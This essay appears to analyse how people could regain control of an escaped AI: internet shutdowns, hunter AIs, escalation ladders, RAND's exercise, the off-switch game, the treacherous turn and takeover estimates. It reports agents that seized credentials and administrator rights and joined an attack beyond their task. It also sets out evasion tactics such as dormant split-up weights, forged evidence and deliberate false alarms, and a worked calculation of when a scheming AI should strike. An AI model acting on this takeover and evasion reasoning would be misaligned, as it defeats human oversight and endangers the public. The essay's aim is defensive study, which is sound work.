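The internet consists of separately run networks that announce to one another which addresses they can reach. If the largest networks all withdrew these announcements at once, almost the whole internet would become unreachable. The US government would need to control nearly all of those networks at the same moment, and most are probably based outside the United States. Automatic systems at other networks might reverse the change, and a capable AI might find routes through smaller networks.

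The second target is the domain name system, which translates website and other names into numerical addresses. It depends on 13 root servers, which 12 organisations run through nearly 2,000 machines around the world. Nine of the organisations have their headquarters in the United States and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so Vermeer considers this the more practical approach. Many computers keep local copies of the system's records, but most lookups would probably fail after a day without the root servers. The system is "a solution to a human problem", he writes, and a capable AI might manage without it by storing the addresses it needed.

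Finally, engineers could physically disconnect the equipment. Networks meet at more than 1,000 exchange points, and companies have laid or planned more than 600 undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Vermeer thinks it is impossible to disconnect everything in time, because private links and satellites would remain.

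A partial shutdown could still slow the spread of a large model. If it cut a copy's connection from one gigabit a second to ten megabits, sending a one-terabyte model would take more than nine days instead of about two hours. But sending a model with 27 billion parameters, stored at half a byte each, would take only three hours. The slower connection would hardly affect copies that exchanged only short messages. The measure would therefore be least effective against the small models on household devices, which are the hardest to find.

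None of these methods deletes any copies. People would have to do that separately, and Vermeer points out that they would have to organise it without the internet.

Iran offers some evidence of what a long internet shutdown is like. The government cut ordinary users off for about 88 days during its 2026 war with the United States and Israel, according to New Lines Magazine's *Iran's Internet Blackout Was Decades in the Making*. The monitoring group NetBlocks called the blackout "unsurpassed in scale and severity in a connected society", RFE/RL's *Internet Shutdown Adds To The Costs Of War For Iranians* reports. A member of Iran's Chamber of Commerce estimated the direct cost at $30–40 million a day and indirect losses at probably twice that, according to OPB's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026).

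Together these come to $90–120 million a day, or a little over a dollar for each of Iran's 90 million people. At the same rate, a worldwide shutdown would cost roughly $8–11 billion a day. The true figure would almost certainly be higher, because Iran kept a domestic network running and richer economies depend more on the internet. (The war and an American blockade were damaging Iran's economy at the same time, so even the original estimate is rough.)

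An AI already inside Iran could also have kept spreading over the domestic network. People could bypass the blackout with terminals for Starlink, the satellite internet service, which cost about $550 in neighbouring markets but sold in Iran for as much as $2,000, according to Internet Policy Review's *The price of access*. An escaped AI with money and a human helper could presumably buy one too.

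### Sending AI after AI

Vermeer's third option is to use the two AI tools mentioned earlier. Digital vermin would compete with the escaped system for computing resources, and a hunter would delete it. He thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options, though they are still highly speculative.

The vermin would break into machines, copy themselves and use up processing time on useless calculations. This would also harm everyone else who used those machines. Ideally, the vermin would have an off switch for use after the crisis, but Vermeer treats it as optional because the escaped AI might find the switch and use it first. Without a switch, people might be left with both the escaped AI and the vermin on their machines.

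A hunter AI does less collateral damage if it works properly. The restrictions needed to keep it under control might weaken it, but its owners could give it whole data centres, while the escaped AI would have to steal or rent every chip. Vermeer thinks this advantage might make up for the restrictions.

Somebody has already tried using one self-spreading program to remove another. In August 2003 the Welchia worm spread through Windows computers, deleted the Blaster worm and tried to install Microsoft's fix. Its search for more machines generated so much traffic that it overloaded many of the networks it was meant to clean. Neither worm could adapt, so the episode is weak evidence about which of two capable AIs would win a contest. It suggests, however, that even a helpful program can do considerable damage when it spreads without permission.

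Vermeer also considers using the three options in layers: the hunters first, then an internet shutdown to limit the AI's ability to spread, and the nuclear pulse as a last resort. Gruetzemacher would instead keep the hunters for the cleanup. Hunters released first have to chase copies that can still multiply. If they are released after the shutdown, they may have no way to reach the copies, so responders would probably have to reconnect one area at a time and clean it before moving on.

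### Matching the response to the danger

Gruetzemacher divides responses into three classes, according to how much of society's infrastructure they disrupt. For an AI that is working against human control, they form a ladder:

| Class | Measures against an adversarial AI | Disruption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, deploying AI against it | At most a single data centre |
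| 1 | Dividing or shutting down networks, denying it compute, coordinating with other countries | Significant limits on critical infrastructure |
| 2 | Shutting down power and production | Catastrophic harm, accepted to prevent something worse |

The idea of a ladder comes from nuclear strategy, where each step is partly a signal to the opponent. Here it is mainly meant to keep the response proportionate, and each step needs approval from more senior officials than the last. Responders keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. But the circuit breakers he recommends for accidents are meant to reset quickly, like the trading halts stock exchanges use during a crash.

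Gruetzemacher expects a sudden jump between the first two classes, because an AI that has spread beyond one data centre has probably spread well beyond two or three. He also warns that Class 1 works only if the AI depends on infrastructure that the authorities can reach, and an AI running on household devices may not depend on any.

Escalating step by step has another weakness against an AI that learns, which is that the AI can use each step to anticipate the next. A government that starts by closing cloud accounts may give it time to move to stolen machines. Starting with a stronger measure avoids this but does more harm if the alarm is false.

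Gruetzemacher suggests that the damage needed to justify each class of response should roughly equal the damage the response would do. This sensibly guards against overreaction, but a shutdown works best early, so officials need to count the damage they expect to prevent as well as the damage they can already see.

### Containment and eradication

His sequence has two stages. The first, containment, targets the data centres, networks, robots, factories and power supplies the AI depends on, so that it can no longer act freely. The AI can survive this stage. The second, eradication, which he calls threat neutralization, removes the AI before anyone restores the systems switched off in the first stage.

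If people lift containment too soon, the surviving copies regain their networks and hardware, and the danger returns to nearly what it was before. The situation could even be worse than at the start, because the surviving copies would have information about the measures people had used, and a public that had already been through one shutdown might refuse another.

That outcome isn't inevitable, because responders can use the time to fix the flaws that let the AI in, close its accounts and replace stolen credentials. However, most computers receive security fixes over the internet, so a complete network shutdown would delay the repairs needed before the network could safely be restored.

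Responders also need to know when they have finished. A dormant system like the one described earlier, hidden in pieces on household devices, would give them nothing to detect until the networks returned.

Suppose officials think there is an even chance that a copy has survived. If any surviving copy would be active and have a 10% chance of revealing itself each week, half a year of silence would reduce the chance that one remained to about 6%. But if officials think a surviving copy is as likely to be dormant as active, the same silence would leave a 35% chance that one remained. Further waiting would never bring that below a third, because a copy that stays dormant would not reveal itself.

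Dormancy is also risky for the AI, because people throw away, reset and lose devices. Suppose the AI splits its weights into 100 pieces, keeps each piece on three devices, and loses a fifth of the devices every year. It would have about a 45% chance of still having every piece after one year, and less than 1% after two. It could improve its chances by making more copies beforehand, though that would give searchers more to find. An AI built on an open model would need to store only its notes and instructions, which might take up no more space than a photograph.

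Gruetzemacher says the only certain method is to leave some of the containment in place indefinitely. People might restore electricity, for example, but keep computers disconnected from one another. Replacing the networks and computers would make people almost completely confident that the AI was gone. He doubts that anyone would do this unless the damage was nearly on the scale of an existential catastrophe, particularly because the AI would probably stay quiet and people would be tempted to reconnect.

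Responders would more likely bring systems back in stages. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting data centres in a "safe mode" for diagnosis until responders have verified that the threat is gone. They could then reconnect one region and watch it closely before reconnecting the next. An AI might wait until the last region is reconnected, but it would continue to face the disadvantages of waiting until then.

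### The Robot Insurgency exercise

All of this assumes that officials know they are fighting an AI. RAND tested how they might behave before they knew. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. (Vermeer was among those who wrote the report, and Gruetzemacher reviewed Vermeer's own paper, so this is still a small field.)

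Fifty people took part. Seventeen were current or former US government officials, including former deputy secretaries, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In each two-hour session, participants played the senior officials who advise the president on national security, and a RAND facilitator played the national security adviser.

In the first half, a huge cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and reports of similar attacks were coming in from around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible. The players had to say whom they suspected, how the United States should respond and how to prevent another attack.

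The second half took place a week later. Investigators had confirmed that AI agents were behind the attack and that nobody controlled them. The agents had spread worldwide and begun taking over factories, without communicating or revealing any motive. The players had to reconsider their earlier advice and recommend new action.

The players prioritised identifying the attacker because the best responses to different attackers conflicted. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent a Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help.

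An AI that understood this would have a strong reason to frame someone. The July agents had already shown they could forge records. Forged evidence against Beijing could delay cooperation between the two governments even if it convinced Washington only briefly.

The players also suggested steps that would make sense whoever was responsible: strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These measures are mostly local, and in the first half they would have been far easier to justify than anything in Vermeer's paper.

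In every run, players doubted that the United States could shut down such machines on a wide scale. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable or which to unplug first, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. In two runs they disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy machines that might be infected. Some thought the scale of the threat might justify it, while others feared that people would wreck equipment the country needed.

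The exercise is reasonable evidence about what experienced officials would want to know, but much weaker evidence about what would work, because the players never had to carry out their plans against an opponent. They were also given certainty after a week, whereas a real government might have to choose while the evidence was still inconclusive.

### When is a shutdown worth ordering?

Let p be the probability that the threat is real, C the harm a shutdown would do, e the probability that it would work, and L the loss it would avert. The shutdown does its harm whether or not the threat is real, but it brings a benefit only if the threat is real and the shutdown works. The expected benefit is therefore p × e × L, and the shutdown is worth ordering only if

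p > C / (eL)

The numbers below are only illustrative, with harm measured in units of one ordinary shutdown:

| Situation | C | e | L | Minimum probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 | 0.5 | 20 | 10% |
| Greater dependence on the network triples the harm | 3 | 0.5 | 20 | 30% |
| Delay halves the chance of success | 1 | 0.25 | 20 | 20% |
| Both | 3 | 0.25 | 20 | 60% |
| A small, early measure | 0.05 | 0.1 | 20 | 2.5% |

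A government that becomes more dependent on its networks therefore needs much stronger evidence before it can justify switching them off. But waiting for that evidence can make the shutdown less likely to succeed. In the starting case, if a week's delay halves the chance of success, the information gained must at least double the officials' estimate of the danger for the shutdown to remain worthwhile.

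The last row best supports the case for a ladder of measures. Slight evidence can justify a weak measure if it does very little harm. OpenAI's new half-hour rule for alerts follows the same logic, since pausing a test harms the company little and society hardly at all.

The formula leaves out the possibility that a failed shutdown makes things worse, which was one of Vermeer's main worries about the nuclear pulse. Suppose a failed shutdown against a real threat would leave people another 10 units worse off, because they had disabled the computers and communications they needed to fight back. The minimum probability in the starting case would then double to 20%.

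If L represents human extinction, the calculation can seem to justify almost anything. Raising L from 20 to 20,000 lowers the minimum probability to one in 10,000, and officials could then order a shutdown on a rumour. Nobody can measure such small probabilities reliably, so the formula is little help. Gruetzemacher wants extremely high confidence before a Class 2 response, but admits that officials may be unable to get it quickly.

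### False alarms

If officials order shutdowns when the probability of a real threat is just over 10%, about nine in ten of those shutdowns will be false alarms. The calculation accounts for these mistakes, but voters might not tolerate them. If a mistaken shutdown closed hospitals and emptied shops, the next government would probably demand much more proof before ordering another, possibly when the threat was real.

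False alarms are likely because real escapes on this scale should be rare. Suppose one suspicious incident in 1,000 is real, and a detection system catches 90% of the real ones but also raises the alarm in 1% of the harmless ones. When it raises the alarm, the chance that the threat is real is only about 8%. If a second system with the same accuracy also raises the alarm, the chance rises to 89%.

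The second system helps this much only if it fails for different reasons from the first. Two monitors that read the same forged logs would provide little more evidence than one. An AI might also deliberately set off false alarms until people stopped responding to them.

For these reasons Gruetzemacher generally opposes automatic triggers for Class 2 measures, with a possible exception for an emergency in which the AI has already damaged people's ability to respond. If officials couldn't contact the people who run the infrastructure, those people might need standing instructions to shut it down unless told otherwise. A severe storm or an ordinary network failure might set off this nationwide dead man's switch.

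### States that refuse

If only one country shuts the AI down, it could still run in others. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that no country could manage a widespread incident without either cooperating with other countries or violating their sovereignty. He lists the lack of any discussion of this as one of his framework's main limitations.

If success requires ten countries to take part and each has an independent 90% chance of agreeing, all ten will agree only about 35% of the time. In the starting case, this reduces e from 0.5 to about 0.17 and raises the minimum probability from 10% to 29%. If the shutdown is also three times as harmful, the minimum becomes 86%. A country that would have joined if it expected the others to join may then reasonably refuse.

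Governments could have other reasons to refuse. They might not believe evidence that a rival won't fully share, or might suspect that the rival wants to damage their economy. Shutdowns also have a poor reputation as security measures. New Lines Magazine reports that Iran's government justified one in 2025 as a way to stop an enemy from using its networks, and cut the internet again during protests in January 2026. A government might also see no urgent problem if the AI was quietly paying its own bills in that country.

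If a country refused to cooperate, others could try to isolate it by disconnecting its cables and blocking its networks. That would do less harm than a worldwide shutdown and wouldn't need the country's permission. But satellites and indirect routes would remain, and isolation wouldn't affect copies that had already left the country. Attacking its data centres or power supply might stop more of the copies, but would risk starting a war.

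Governments will probably agree more easily if they have discussed the problem before they need each other's help. Players in all four runs of RAND's exercise wanted a back channel to China for this purpose. Vermeer looked for measures that America could take alone, but concludes that authorities would have to rely heavily on fast action with partners, arranged before the crisis.

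## Is there a point after which control cannot be regained?

More copies, deeper dependence and slower responses all make recovery gradually harder. Some theorists argue that there is also a threshold beyond which recovery is impossible, because an AI sufficiently more capable than the people trying to stop it would win any contest with them. Nobody can test this directly, because no AI has such a lead. But the argument depends on several claims that people can examine separately, beginning with the claim that an AI would resist being stopped.

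### Why an AI might resist

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources "unless explicitly counteracted". In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a conference presentation, he gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Even if nobody gives it a survival instinct, it will try to stop people from unplugging it, because it can't play while it is off. It will also break into other machines to copy itself and steal resources, because the copies and resources help it play more chess.

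In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He also argued that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal. If he is right, making an AI more intelligent won't by itself make its goals harmless.

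The intermediate goals Bostrom describes for an AI include survival and keeping its present final goals, since an AI that people retrain to pursue something else will stop working toward its current goals. He considers keeping final goals in a sense more fundamental than survival for software, which can copy itself or move to new hardware. An AI might therefore let its operators stop one copy if it expected another system to carry on with the same goals, and the operators could mistake this for obedience.

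The July agents behaved partly as the thesis predicts. Their task was only to pass a test, yet they collected credentials and administrator rights because these were useful for passing it. They showed less sign of the self-protection that Omohundro expected, since OpenAI saw little evidence that they tried to thwart human reviewers.

### How strong is the tendency?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow accepts Bostrom's starting point and imagines a superintelligent agent (one far more capable than any person) whose desires are sampled at random from all possible desires. This agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two actions. For example, it is no more likely to prefer surviving to dying than the reverse, because some possible desires favour each.

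Weak biases appear when the agent has more options or makes a series of choices. It is somewhat more likely to choose actions with predictable results. In one of Gallow's examples with three actions, the probabilities are 38%, 33% and 29% instead of a third each. In many decisions, the agent is also more likely to keep its current desires than to change them, as Bostrom expected.

Finally, the agent tends to choose actions that allow more choices later. Suppose it can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait and choose one of nine others. Today's prize will be its favourite only one time in ten, so it will probably wait. But this tendency does not always favour staying switched on. In Gallow's counterexample, the agent can choose a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Roulette leads to more possible choices, so an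 agent with random desires will probably play.

Gallow concludes that the thesis is mostly false and gives at best weak support to Bostrom's fear of catastrophe. But Gallow's imaginary agent has goals picked at random, while companies train real agents to finish long tasks. An agent can't finish a task if somebody stops it halfway, so real agents may be more inclined to keep running than Gallow's. Companies can also train them to accept being stopped.

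A well-known mathematical argument that an AI would resist shutdown has the same weakness. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved, for a simplified world, that keeping options open is the best policy under most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes. Being off is a single outcome with no further options. If an agent could reach ten other outcomes by staying on, and each of the eleven was equally likely to be its favourite, it would prefer to be off only one time in eleven.

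Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies with a thought experiment called Dreamland. Engineers replace the off state with a huge network of harmless states, where the agent can only do things like count sheep and can never leave. Dreamland now contains most of the outcomes, so by the same reasoning most agents would go there. If that is right, engineers have an easy way to make AI safe. It seems much more likely that the reasoning is wrong, and that we can learn little about what a real agent will do by counting outcomes.

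Thorstad's main objection is that agents often don't pursue things that would be useful to them. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. The argument ends in catastrophe only if an AI wants power so much that it would accept permanently disempowering humanity to get it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which seek power without destroying every competitor. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute another part of the thesis, arguing that an agent can be perfectly rational about means without preserving its goals.

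Thorstad also thinks that language models understand morality too well to pursue a badly worded goal at any cost. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, and it refused. That refusal is weak evidence of how agents behave while carrying out tasks, since many of the July agents recognised that the attack on Hugging Face was outside their task and joined it anyway.

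These objections are stronger against predictions of extinction than against the worry that control can't be regained. An AI doesn't have to want to rule the world to be hard to stop. If copying itself to another server takes almost no effort, a mild preference for finishing its work might be enough to make it do so.

### The off-switch game

Designers might avoid the problem by building an AI that wants people to be able to stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when an AI would want this. Their game has a robot that wants whatever is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait, which gives the human a chance to switch it off.

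Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 0.8 probability of being worth +10 to the human and a 0.2 probability of being worth −20. The expected values are:

- acting at once: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4
- switching itself off: 0
- deferring to a human who always judges correctly: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

The robot does best by leaving the switch alone. If the human presses it, the robot learns that the action would have been bad and is better off not having taken it.

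Human error reduces this advantage. If the human wrongly blocks a share b of good actions and wrongly allows a share m of bad ones, deferring is worth 8(1 − b) − 4m. If the human allows no bad actions but blocks more than half of the good ones, deferring is worth less than the 4 the robot would get by disabling the switch. Smaller errors of both kinds can also remove the advantage. With b at 30% and m at 40%, deferring is worth exactly 4, and any more error makes disabling the switch the better choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't let the toddler it is taking to preschool switch it off.

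The robot's confidence also affects whether it should defer. If it is 99% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring to a perfect human is worth 9.9. If the human wrongly blocks more than about 2% of good actions, deferring becomes the worse choice. An AI that learns a great deal about what people want, or becomes overconfident, may therefore lose its reason to tolerate correction. Designers can keep it less certain than the evidence warrants, but that makes it less useful.

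*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error. The robot's choice depends on only five statistics. Neither version covers a robot that can learn about the human's wishes in other ways. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that such a robot might disable the switch, learn about those wishes, and then decide for itself.

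The game also assumes that the robot cares about the human's interests and that the switch works. Suppose that in half the cases where the human presses the switch, another copy carries out the bad action anyway. Deferring to a perfect human is then worth 6 instead of 8. If another copy always does so, deferring is worth 4, the same as acting at once. The result can help designers build an AI that leaves a working switch alone, but it does not help operators whose switch no longer reaches every copy.

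### The treacherous turn

An AI that wanted to escape human control would have good reason to hide that aim while people could still stop it. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, calls the result a treacherous turn, in which the AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes without warning once it is strong enough.

In a story from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, driverless vehicles and military robots have fewer accidents as they become more intelligent, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a far more capable AI in a sandbox, see only good behaviour and let it out. Their tests cannot distinguish an AI that shares their aims from one that is waiting for a chance to act against them.

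An AI can turn on its operators without a long period of deception. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being helpful and making money. Later it becomes capable enough to implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain, which achieves the goal more reliably. Testers would find no hidden plan in the early versions because there wasn't one.

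Whether a scheming AI would wait to attempt a takeover depends on what it expects to happen in the meantime. Suppose it values a successful takeover at 100 and failure or being replaced at 0, and has a 30% chance of success now and a 60% chance next year. Trying now is worth 30. If there is a 10% chance that its developer replaces it before next year, waiting is worth 0.9 × 60 = 54, so it should wait. If the chance of replacement is 60%, waiting is worth only 0.4 × 60 = 24, so it should try now.

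Gruetzemacher thinks an AI might take significant risks in this situation. An AI that expected its replacement to have similar goals would have less reason to hurry. Bostrom suggests that it might even malfunction on purpose, so that its engineers would draw the wrong lesson and trust the next model more.

### A decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom's "treacherous turn" succeeds once the AI has a decisive strategic advantage, his term for a lead in power large enough to achieve complete world domination. Attempts to stop an AI with such an advantage will fail by definition, so the difficult question is whether any AI could get one.

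In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) points out that whether control can be regained depends on the opposition the AI faces as well as on its ability. An AI may be a brilliant hacker by today's standards, but it will face the defences of its own time, which other AIs will help to run. Even an AI more capable than people would have limits. New weapons or computer chips, for example, may need laboratories, factories and experiments that take time, however clever the designer is.

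Carlsmith also thinks people could lose control without any single AI dominating the world. Chimpanzees have little say over their future, even though no one human or institution rules the planet. Many competing AIs could leave people in a similar position.

An AI might also become impossible to remove well before it could conquer anyone. Carlsmith imagines one with so many backup copies that people would have to shut down the internet or destroy every existing computer to get rid of it. They might decide that this would do too much damage and let the AI keep some of its power instead, and that decision could be the point of no return. Carlsmith considers this situation dire and doubts it would be stable, because an AI with long-term goals would probably keep trying to gain more power.

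### Would people get a second attempt?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, think people wouldn't regain control of a sufficiently powerful AI once it had escaped. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that engineers can test their methods only on AIs too weak to kill everyone, but the methods then have to work on an AI that is strong enough to do so. If the methods fail, nobody will be left to correct the mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can't bring back for repairs.

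One premise of this argument, that methods that work on a weaker AI may well fail on a stronger one, has good support. Carlsmith explains that training could cause this, because penalising an AI for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies its trainers can detect. The decline in how well monitors catch misbehaving agents also suggests that existing safeguards may not keep working.

The premise that a superior AI would win is harder to support. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the contest to a game against a strong chess program, which you can predict you will lose even though you can't predict its moves. But in chess both sides start with the same pieces. With a large enough handicap even the best program loses, and an AI that has just escaped starts with far less money and computing power than its opponents. Nobody knows how large a lead in ability would make up for that.

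People might also approach the threshold gradually and learn from each generation of AI. This would help, but it would also mean taking the risk repeatedly. If safeguards have a 98% chance of carrying over from each generation to the next, they have about a 67% chance of lasting through twenty steps. Repairs between generations could improve those odds if people can see the failures and the failures are small enough to survive.

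First attempts at difficult projects can succeed. NASA identified 344 parts of the James Webb Space Telescope that could each have ruined the mission by failing, and the telescope worked after its launch in 2021. But its engineers understood the mechanisms in detail and postponed the launch for years to test them. The telescope also had no reason to behave differently during a test. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI developers lack this kind of understanding because they grow their systems through training instead of designing each part.

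### What the theorem about containment proves

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues claim to prove a different kind of limit. They start from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no general method can always tell whether a program will finish or run forever.

Suppose a perfect harm checker could tell whether any program will harm people. For any program T, we could write a new program that runs T in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program does harm only if T finishes, so checking it would show whether T finishes. Turing showed that this cannot be determined for every program, so a perfect harm checker cannot exist.

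Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as stopping a machine whenever there is reason to predict harm and letting it act otherwise. They reason that nobody can write a procedure that perfectly contains a superintelligent machine, because such a machine could run any program.

The proof is sound, but perfect containment is an unusually demanding standard. The theorem doesn't rule out a cautious guard that blocks every action it can't show to be safe, though such a guard will sometimes block harmless actions, which makes the AI less useful. A guard can also enforce simple limits, such as refusing all payments above $100, without predicting everything the AI might do. Cutting the power to a computer stops the program running on it, whether or not anyone can predict what the program would have done.

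The proof also doesn't depend on the machine being intelligent. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that it applies equally to the programs on a phone. People run billions of programs without a formal guarantee of safety and are confident in practice that these programs won't start a nuclear war. Alfonseca and colleagues caution that it isn't obvious whether this confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

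No method works for all programs, but people can still find methods that work for the ones they care about, as the paper's own example shows. The paper describes a class of tiny programs with five internal states. People believed that about 40 of them would run forever but hadn't proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration settled every five-state case with a computer-checked proof. The theorem does rule out using one program to guarantee that the risk from every other program is zero.

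### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith, who wrote his report while at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, broke the case for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true:

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building highly capable AIs that plan and understand power becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
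| Building ones that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that will but look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed AIs seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of his premises and gets about 5%. He calls this estimate highly unstable, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. If the first two premises were now certain and the other probabilities were unchanged, the product would be about 10%.

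Multiplying the probabilities of a series of premises can give an estimate that is too low or too high. A long list of somewhat doubtful premises can make almost anything look unlikely, and a catastrophe might happen by a route that isn't on the list. The estimate can be too high if each premise sounds plausible because the reader has already accepted the overall story.

Carlsmith's fifth premise is that people fail to regain control and are permanently disempowered. In his original estimates, the first four premises have about a 13.5% chance of all being true. If they are, the fifth has a 40% chance of being true, which leaves a 60% chance that people prevent permanent disempowerment. He therefore considered a trillion-dollar failure that people survive with some control (about 8%) more likely than one that ends in permanent disempowerment (about 5.4%). If the fifth premise's probability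 were 80% instead, the probability that all the premises are true would double to about 10%. If it were 4%, that probability would fall to 0.5%.

Carlsmith gives several reasons to think that people might succeed. Weaker AIs will probably misbehave first, where people can catch them, and frightening incidents can change laws and markets quickly. Nuclear accidents helped to greatly reduce the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States. Ethical concerns have also largely kept people from cloning humans, though the technology might have allowed it.

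He is doubtful because recognising a problem doesn't solve it, and because more capable AIs will be better at misbehaving only when they can get away with it. Reckless companies may also continue after cautious ones stop. He compares this with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and had begun to agree about the danger by the 1980s, but decades later the problem was still getting worse.

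Permanence may be the hardest part of the fifth premise to establish. Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as permanent only if people have no realistic way to restore their influence over civilisation's long-term course. They stress that evidence of severe disruption isn't evidence of permanence. If people had an independent 1% chance each year of regaining control, they would have about a 63% chance of doing so within a century.

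An AI that kept strengthening its position would reduce the yearly chance of regaining control. If that chance were 1% for the first decade and halved each decade after that, the total chance of recovery would never exceed about 18%. Most of that total would come from the first two decades, although there would be no single moment when control became impossible to regain.

### AI as normal technology

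The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the view of AI behind most of these arguments. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. Such technologies can transform society, but only over decades, as people find uses for them and reorganise their work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the way people worked in them.

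Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power. An AI may be very good at planning, but it can control a hospital or an army only if it has access to one. They expect organisations to demand evidence that an AI is reliable in minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. An AI that took its instructions too literally would fail those early tests. They also expect people to limit AIs with methods engineers already use, such as restricted permissions, audits and circuit breakers. They treat deception by AIs as an engineering problem.

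They also doubt that greater intelligence always brings a large advantage. They expect AI to do little better than trained people at forecasting world events or persuading people to act against their own interests, because chance and people's resistance to persuasion limit what anyone can achieve. If they are right, any AI that begins without power may be unable to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

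An AI may not have to earn trust before it can do serious harm, because it may take access that nobody gave it. OpenAI never decided to trust its July agents with administrator rights on its own cluster or at Hugging Face. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that better permissions would have stopped the agents, and that Hugging Face soon removed them. The incident therefore supports their claim that ordinary security matters, but it weakens the claim that an AI has to earn trust first.

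Bostrom's argument suggests that an AI waiting for a chance to seize power would perform well in minor tasks to be given more important ones. Early tests would catch a clumsy or overly literal AI, but a scheming one might pass them and be promoted.

Slow adoption can also delay defences. If a hospital takes ten years to let AI run its equipment, an escaped AI has less to seize, but the hospital may take just as long to install AI defences. Meanwhile, the few companies that have the most capable models are using them to build the next generation, and they can do this however slowly hospitals adopt AI.

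The two sides have since narrowed their disagreement. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint essay in the magazine *Asterisk* with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until it could match people at essentially everything, and that such an AI would not be normal if companies developed and deployed it in the near future.

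### The facts in dispute

Much of the remaining disagreement is about speed. If the most capable AIs improve slowly enough, people will see failures, change their institutions and improve their defences before the next serious test. If those changes take three years, the length of task an agent can complete would grow between 35-fold and 512-fold at the doubling times mentioned earlier, and defences designed around the original failure might be of little use.

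The sides also disagree about how much power an AI can get from intelligence alone. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a sufficiently intelligent AI to find routes that nobody has thought to block, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to run into the same obstacles as everyone else. Researchers could get some evidence from controlled contests in which a strong AI with little money and few permissions competes against weaker AIs with far more of both. They could then measure how large a handicap the strong AI can overcome. But such contests would have to leave out much of what matters in the real world, including most of the people an AI might persuade or pay.

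Researchers can more easily study whether good behaviour in weaker AIs predicts good behaviour in stronger ones. Before testing each new model, its developers could use older models to predict how often it will deceive its users or get round its limits. If their predictions keep coming true, that supports the view that people can learn gradually. If new models repeatedly misbehave in ways that older ones gave no sign of, that strengthens the argument that people get only one attempt. An AI that hid its behaviour well enough would make the predictions look accurate, so researchers would also need evidence beyond the AI's control.

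## What can be prepared so that recovery stays possible?

People can prepare for an escape without settling whether any AI could be beyond recovery. Each measure in the table removes a particular obstacle, and nearly all of them have to be in place before an escape.

| Measure | Obstacle it removes | Main cost | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting the weights | Copies on other people's hardware | Slower research, less flexible service | Partial |
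| Inventory of copies and credentials | Not knowing when a clean-up is finished | Constant record-keeping | Partial |
| Permissions that expire | Access that outlasts a shutdown | Outages when a renewal fails | Available, unevenly used |
| Rehearsed shutdown | Tools that have quietly stopped working | Lost work | Little public evidence |
| Customer checks | Anonymous renting of chips | Delay, less privacy | Common, of varying depth |
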